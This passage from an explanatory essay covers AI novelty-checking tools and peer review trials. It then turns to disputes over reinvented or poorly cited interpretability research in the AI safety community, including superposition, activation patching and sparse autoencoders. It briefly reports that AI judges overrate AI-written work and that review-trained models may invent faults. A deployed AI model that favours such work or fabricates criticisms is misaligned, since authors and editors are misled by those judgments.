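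In *PRISM*'s test, DeepReview received the lowest novelty score, 0.769, and SEA the highest, 0.854. Praise is easier to support than criticism under this method, so the test may favor deferential reviews. Differences between the underlying models could also explain part of the gap.

In *NovBench*, GPT-4o wrote fewer negative comments about novelty than human reviewers did, but another version of SEA wrote more. Wu and colleagues suspect that training on peer reviews can make a model too critical and even lead it to invent faults.

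AI judges also seem to overrate work written by AI. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), they rated research questions written by models as highly novel and strongly preferred them to questions from real papers. Specialists preferred the questions from real papers, which they found broader and less obvious.

### AI reviews at conferences

Conferences have begun to use AI in reviewing without testing whether it recognises old work. In 2025, ICLR gave reviewers AI feedback on the quality of more than 20,000 reviews.

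The first large trial of complete AI reviews took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its papers between August and November 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside their human reviews. The system searched for related literature while assessing each paper's significance. It gave no scores and did not replace any reviewers. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each.

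In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The AI's biggest advantage was in spotting technical errors. Among reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

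The main results do not separate comments about novelty from other comments, so they don't show how many of the overlooked points, if any, were earlier papers. People who answered the survey may also have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. A conference could get a clearer answer by running the same system on a few dozen papers with known precedents.

### Many users, one index

Several of these tools, including *PRISM*, Elicit and the AI Scientist, search Semantic Scholar. They will all miss a precedent that is not in Semantic Scholar, no matter how many people run a check.

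Nobody seems to have measured how often novelty checks miss a paper because their index lacks it, but Lau and Golder's test of Elicit gives a rough idea. Semantic Scholar lacked 15 of the 206 eligible medical studies they knew of, or 7%. Any tool that searches only that index would miss those 15. The index may cover older work and work outside medicine less well.

Reviewers' searches overlap more when they use the same software. If three reviewers use the same tool and get the same results, the second and third searches add nothing, but three reports of no earlier work could still make an editor much too confident that the paper is new.

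Tools can also share a rule about what counts as evidence. For every paper, the AAAI-26 system followed instructions to cite only work published at relevant venues. The novelty checker in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) may not use blogs, news articles or informal summaries. Such rules keep out unreliable sources, but they also exclude public prior art, such as the blog post that contained the earlier solution to Erdős problem #659.

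## Interpretability research in the AI safety community

Some AI novelty tools ignore blogs and forums, where AI safety researchers published much of their early work on interpretability. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a neural network. As a network runs, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. Anyone running the network can read these numbers, but no programmer chose them, so researchers have to discover what they mean.

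Academic researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began studying how language models work internally in about 2016. AI safety researchers took up the same subject around 2021, and critics soon accused them of repeating earlier academic work.

### Two communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the two groups formed. The academics looked for neurons that responded to sentiment or grammar. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to test whether a model's activations contained information such as a word's part of speech. A workshop for this research began in 2018, and by 2020 the main NLP conference had a track for it.

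The other group came from image recognition. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began using the term "mechanistic interpretability" for working out a network's algorithms from its neurons and the connections between them. He wanted to distinguish this from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. The approach was new in image recognition. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the group's goals and methods there largely continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

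Many people who joined the AI safety community's interpretability research came from outside NLP, and they often joined because they feared that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI research. Many NLP researchers did not know about this work. Popular guides for newcomers often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, which left out the first five years of academic work.

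*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the wider AI safety field in which Ahmed and colleagues also describe close-knit networks with their own jargon. They warn that such a community may come to think too much alike.

The two groups clashed when the safety researchers began submitting to academic conferences. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, another NLP researcher, complained that a paper on controlling language models through their internal representations had ignored about five years of relevant work. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, the mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

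Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the academic side, and much of their evidence for the clash is social media posts. The posts show that NLP researchers were annoyed, but not how often they were right. The groups have since moved closer together. Saphra co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey that treats the academic work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability.

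### Casper's charge

The best-known criticism came from inside the safety community. Stephen Casper (2023), in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, argued that the community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed several paradigms". He had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading the literature. An interpretability survey he co-wrote drew heavily on the safety community's work in only four of its 21 subsections.

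Casper's examples vary in strength. One concerns *circuits*, groups of components inside a network that together perform a task. To explain a circuit, a researcher guesses what program it is running and then tests the guess. Casper compared the guessing to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. A commenter replied that circuit researchers might well benefit from reading program synthesis textbooks, but that calling their work a reinvention was "far too strong". That seems right, because the fact that another field works on a similar task doesn't mean it had already found a particular result.

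Another example is the softmax linear unit, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022 to make a network's neurons easier to interpret. The unit makes neurons in the same layer compete with one another. Casper pointed out that researchers had long used competition between neurons for this purpose, and that even AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network from 2012, had a form of it. He thought the Anthropic paper cited so little of this work that its method looked newer than it was.

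Casper also criticised contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method for detecting from a model's activations when it is saying something untrue. He considered it a kind of probing and thought the name hid this. The paper called its classifier a probe but did not discuss the research on probing.

### Superposition and its older names

Casper's longest example is a group of terms for cases where neurons do not each stand for one thing. A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car bonnets. *Superposition* is one possible explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, warns against treating the two as the same thing.

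Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out when superposition occurs. Each network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h*, then tries to recover the original:

**h = Wx**

**x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)**

*W* and *b* are numbers that the network learns, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero.

In the simplest case, two features share a single number, *h*, with weights of 1 and −1 and *b* = 0. If the features have values of 0.8 and 0, then *h* = 0.8. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns these into the original values, 0.8 and 0. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, then *h* = 0.3 and the network recovers 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. But if each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, both are present in only 0.25%, so this error is rare.

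The trained networks behaved as this arithmetic suggests. They kept only the most important features when features were common, but packed in extra ones when features were rare, at first in opposite pairs like the one above.

*Entanglement* is an older term, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used in 2012 for representations that mix separate causes of variation, such as the lighting and the angle in a photograph. By 2022 there was enough research on separating these causes to fill a survey. A neuron that responds to both lighting and angle can be called either entangled or polysemantic, so the terms match closely for individual neurons.

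Superposition is a narrower term than entanglement or polysemanticity, because it requires more features than neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons, and the other raises the first neuron and lowers the second. The neurons are entangled and polysemantic because each responds to both features, but they are not in superposition, and a researcher can separate the features by adding and subtracting the two activations. If the same two neurons represented three features, no such combination of activations could separate all three.

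Elhage and colleagues also distinguish their work from that of entanglement researchers, who usually try to train a network so that each dimension matches one cause of variation. Elhage's team started from networks in which many neurons each already match a single feature, and asked why the others don't. Casper was not persuaded by a similar argument that Olah and colleagues made in a 2020 paper, which mentioned entanglement only briefly and without a citation.

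*Distributed coding* is older still. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to compare ways in which neurons could represent things. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023), a note by Olah, argues that the idea of a distributed representation combines two different things, composition and superposition. With three colours and three shapes, for example, there are nine coloured shapes to represent:

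- A local code has one neuron for each coloured shape, which takes nine neurons.
- A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, which takes six. It can represent a red square without ever having met one.
- A dense code gives each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern across four neurons, which is enough because four neurons that are either on or off have 16 patterns.

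Only the dense code has fewer neurons than there are basic features (three colours and three shapes). Thorpe's work is therefore a precedent for part of what Elhage and colleagues studied, but "distributed" also covers the compositional code, which doesn't need superposition.

The word "superposition" also has a longer history than either side reported. Elhage and colleagues said the earliest use they knew of in artificial neural networks was by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, who studied words with several meanings. Casper also named Arora's 2016 paper as the first to use the term in deep learning. But *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) credits Paul Smolensky with a formal definition in 1990. In Smolensky's sense, a network uses superposition if it represents several things together as the sum of its representations of each. For example, the activations for an elephant plus those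 for a pink ball roughly equal those for a picture of both.

Smolensky's definition includes adding vectors together but doesn't require more features than neurons, so it is only a partial precedent. It also came before the deep learning research Casper was discussing. Still, Casper was looking for missed precedents and did not mention this one.

| Term | Early use | Meaning | Relation to superposition in *Toy Models* |
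|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed coding | Thorpe, 1989 | Several neurons together represent each thing | Overlaps when the code is dense |
| Superposition | Smolensky, 1990 | Representations of separate things add up | Needed, but not enough |
| Entanglement | Bengio, 2012 | The same neurons mix separate causes of variation | Broader |
| Polysemanticity | Olah, 2020 | One neuron responds to unrelated things | Something superposition may explain |

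Elhage and colleagues wrote that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea" and linked it to neuroscience, entanglement and compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering long signals from a few measurements. They claimed to be the first to demonstrate it unambiguously in a neural network and to explain when it happens. Casper called their discussion of earlier work much more thorough than that in the 2017 and 2020 papers from Olah's group. Work that used the older terms includes no demonstration of this kind, so theirs appears to be an advance on an old idea.

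### Activation patching and sparse coding

Saphra and Wiegreffe add an example of misplaced credit involving *activation patching*, which tests whether part of a network causes its answer. A researcher might run a model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace some of its activations with those from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the replaced part carries information about the city.

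In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, attributed the technique to a paper from that year on editing facts inside language models. But teams led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda had misattributed the technique rather than reinvented it, but newcomers who relied on his guide would not have known to look for the two years of earlier research.

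*Sparse autoencoders* are a harder case. These tools try to undo superposition by rewriting a model's activations *x* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

**x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ**

Each *dᵢ* is the direction in the activations that stands for one feature, and *fᵢ* is how active that feature is. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

**‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖**

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the λ term penalises using many features at once.

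The underlying method, called sparse coding or dictionary learning, is decades old. Barez and colleagues trace it to work from 1996. Arora's team had already broken each word vector, the list of numbers that represents a word, into a few "atoms of discourse". Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven more NLP papers from 2018 to 2023 on sparse methods.

Anthropic's Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call dictionary learning "a standard method" in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and cite several groups that had already used it on language models. They asked whether it would work on a large commercial model, since eight months earlier they had shown it working only on a one-layer model.

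Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. About 65% of those never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words), which left about 12 million. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and artificially strengthening them changed what the model wrote. The researchers admit that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computations. But no one could have known from earlier work on word vectors whether the method would find interpretable features in a model this large.

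Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the safety researchers with going beyond earlier work on attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier words. NLP researchers had described heads one at a time, but in 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic showed how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after ABABA.

### Repetition, renaming and missing citations

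To show that a result is a rediscovery, a critic needs evidence that earlier work contained the same result and that the later authors did not know about it. Few of the accusations include both kinds of evidence.

| Case | Earlier work | Most likely description |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity | Entanglement | Mostly a new name, with few early citations |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Distributed coding, Arora's word vectors | An advance on an acknowledged idea |
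| Softmax linear units | Competition between neurons | A new version, with few citations |
| Contrast-consistent search | Probing | A new version under a new name |
| Activation patching | Two papers from 2020 | Misplaced credit |
| Sparse autoencoders at scale | Sparse coding | An advance on an acknowledged method |
| Causal scrubbing | Causal abstraction | Possible repetition, not established |

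Some authors knew the earlier work and left it out. Casper himself thought that Olah and colleagues had been aware of the entanglement literature in 2017 and 2020. If he was right, the omission was a failure of citation rather than a rediscovery, but readers would still have had to find out for themselves that the other literature existed.

*Causal scrubbing*, the last case in the table, tests an explanation of a network by swapping the activations that should not matter if the explanation is right. One commenter on Casper's post, who admitted to not having looked closely, thought it might duplicate work on causal abstraction by Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, which tests whether a simple model of a network captures the network's causes and effects. Settling this would require comparing the two methods step by step, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did with AI-written proposals.

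Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about *finite factored sets*, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for reasoning about causes without choosing the variables in advance. One commenter pointed out that many academics were studying the same problem under the name "causal representation learning", and that posts about finite factored sets did not mention their work. When a reader asked where the academic work contained Garrabrant's ideas, the commenter replied that it didn't, and that the two approaches had only the question in common. Another reader added that Garrabrant knew Judea Pearl's standard theory of causality and had explicitly built on it.

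This exchange shows how "someone is already working on this" can turn into "someone has already done this". The commenter reasonably argued that people who do not know a field are unlikely to improve on it, but an argument about the odds cannot show that a particular result is old.

Another reader voted against Casper's post mainly because they thought reframing and reinventing ideas was valuable. The research on superposition gives this view some support, because asking how many features can share a set of neurons, and how rare those features must be, led to experiments with clear answers. But researchers can reframe an idea and still cite earlier work, as the 2022 paper did.

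Critics can also be too quick to call an idea old. One researcher, who in 2022 urged safety researchers to cite academics, recalls that people who dismissed AI safety work as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong. The researcher found that the academic literature rarely contained the exact answer but often had useful ideas. This is a personal impression rather than a count, but the researcher's support for citing academics gave them reason to side with the critics.

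### Related-work sections as a remedy

Academic papers usually have a related-work section, which describes earlier research and explains what the paper adds. In 2022, most forum posts had a short one or none. Nanda's post on how a small network learns modular arithmetic (clock arithmetic) had none. John Wentworth's posts on "natural abstractions", the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, cited physics and statistics but not similar research in machine learning.

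The same researcher pressed forum authors to add these sections, hoping that having to write one would make them read the literature. Some authors resented sharing credit with academics, and others thought academics had nothing useful to offer.

The researcher wrote in a 2026 LessWrong post that they no longer expect related-work sections to have this effect, because authors learn the names of a few earlier papers but rarely search systematically for others. As a reviewer for machine learning conferences, the researcher has often seen related-work sections that badly misrepresent the papers they cite, or suggest that the author read only the abstract. Language models now let authors write these sections with even less reading.

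The post also says that knowing the literature is harder than its author used to think, because there are too many papers and most researchers are right to spend most of their time on their own work. Junior researchers often want to know the literature but haven't learned how to read a paper quickly or check that they have understood it. The author now thinks that teaching these skills, or writing literature reviews for others, would help more than another formal requirement.

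This is one person's experience, but it fits the evidence from medicine, where trials in journals that required a systematic review were hardly more likely to cite one. Related-work sections may still be useful because they give readers something specific to correct. Elhage and colleagues gave the earliest use of "superposition" they knew of, so anyone who had read Smolensky could see what was missing.

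### Forum posts, laboratory notes and search indexes

The AI safety community's work is hard to search because little of it was published as papers. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected the literature on AI alignment, the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

| Type of document | Number |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
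| Papers on the preprint server arXiv | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Lecture and interview transcripts | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Full-length papers elsewhere | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

Papers on arXiv made up 12% of the 6,062 documents. If there were a 50% chance that an idea had a single precedent, and that precedent was equally likely to be any of these documents, a perfect search of arXiv that found nothing would lower the chance only to 47%. This estimate is too pessimistic, because many posts contain no new result and some of the best later became papers. The figures are also from 2022, and safety researchers have published more academic papers since.

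Some results never become papers. Anthropic's interpretability team included minor points in its *Circuits Updates — May 2023* that it was unlikely to write up, and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's comments at a lab meeting. The notes are public, so they count as prior art, but a tool that accepts only papers from recognised venues would exclude them. Results that stay in a private chat group or inside a company are not prior art.

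It is unclear how well search indexes cover the forums. In *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, an undated discussion on LessWrong's sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum, a user found only about 48 of the forum's posts on Google Scholar. The user blamed missing metadata tags for each post's title, author and date. Many authors also use pseudonyms. Another user thought Google had found the posts because academic papers cited them. If so, the index would leave out posts that no academic paper had cited, which are the ones a novelty search most needs to find.

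That count is probably out of date, and most AI novelty tools whose sources are known search Semantic Scholar instead. Semantic Scholar's coverage of forum posts is unknown, so someone checking whether a safety idea is new should also search the forums directly, whatever a novelty tool reports.

Searches can also miss recent work. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on Anthropic's website in May 2024 but reached arXiv only in May 2026, so a tool limited to arXiv would have missed it for two years. Specialists all knew about that paper, but an obscure result could easily go unnoticed for as long. A language model may have learned about old forum posts in training, but not about anything written since. The comment that anticipated Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem #935, for example, was only 12 days old when the run began.

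The field also moves quickly. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-ups published in 2024 to Anthropic's first results with sparse autoencoders. One of the follow-ups is a social media post announcing a set of trained autoencoders. When several teams work on the same idea at once, some will make the same discovery simultaneously, and no literature search could have prevented the repetition.

Poor indexing is a better explanation for academics missing work on the forums than for safety researchers missing the work in Casper's examples. The research on entanglement and probing appeared in ordinary conferences and journals, where any index would have listed it. The safety researchers probably used different terms, followed reading lists that started too late, or did not look.

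### An unmeasured rate

No one has measured how often interpretability researchers, or AI safety researchers in general, rediscover earlier work. Casper chose examples to support an argument, as did Saphra and Wiegreffe, so their examples cannot be used to estimate a rate.

The nearest measurement is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which examined how separate the two fields are by mapping coauthorship among 4,564 researchers with at least two papers each. Groups that rarely write papers together may be more likely to repeat each other's work, but they may also read each other's papers closely. The study excluded citations as a noisy signal of influence and did not compare the papers' content.

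Researchers could estimate how often forum posts repeat earlier work by taking a random sample of posts that claim a new result and paying NLP specialists to search for a close precedent for each. If the specialists found precedents for 10 of 100 posts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 18%. The researchers would also need to ask each post's author what they had read, to learn whether they rediscovered the idea or knew of the earlier work and didn't cite it. A matching sample of academic papers, checked by people who know the forums well, would show whether academics repeat the safety community's work just as often.
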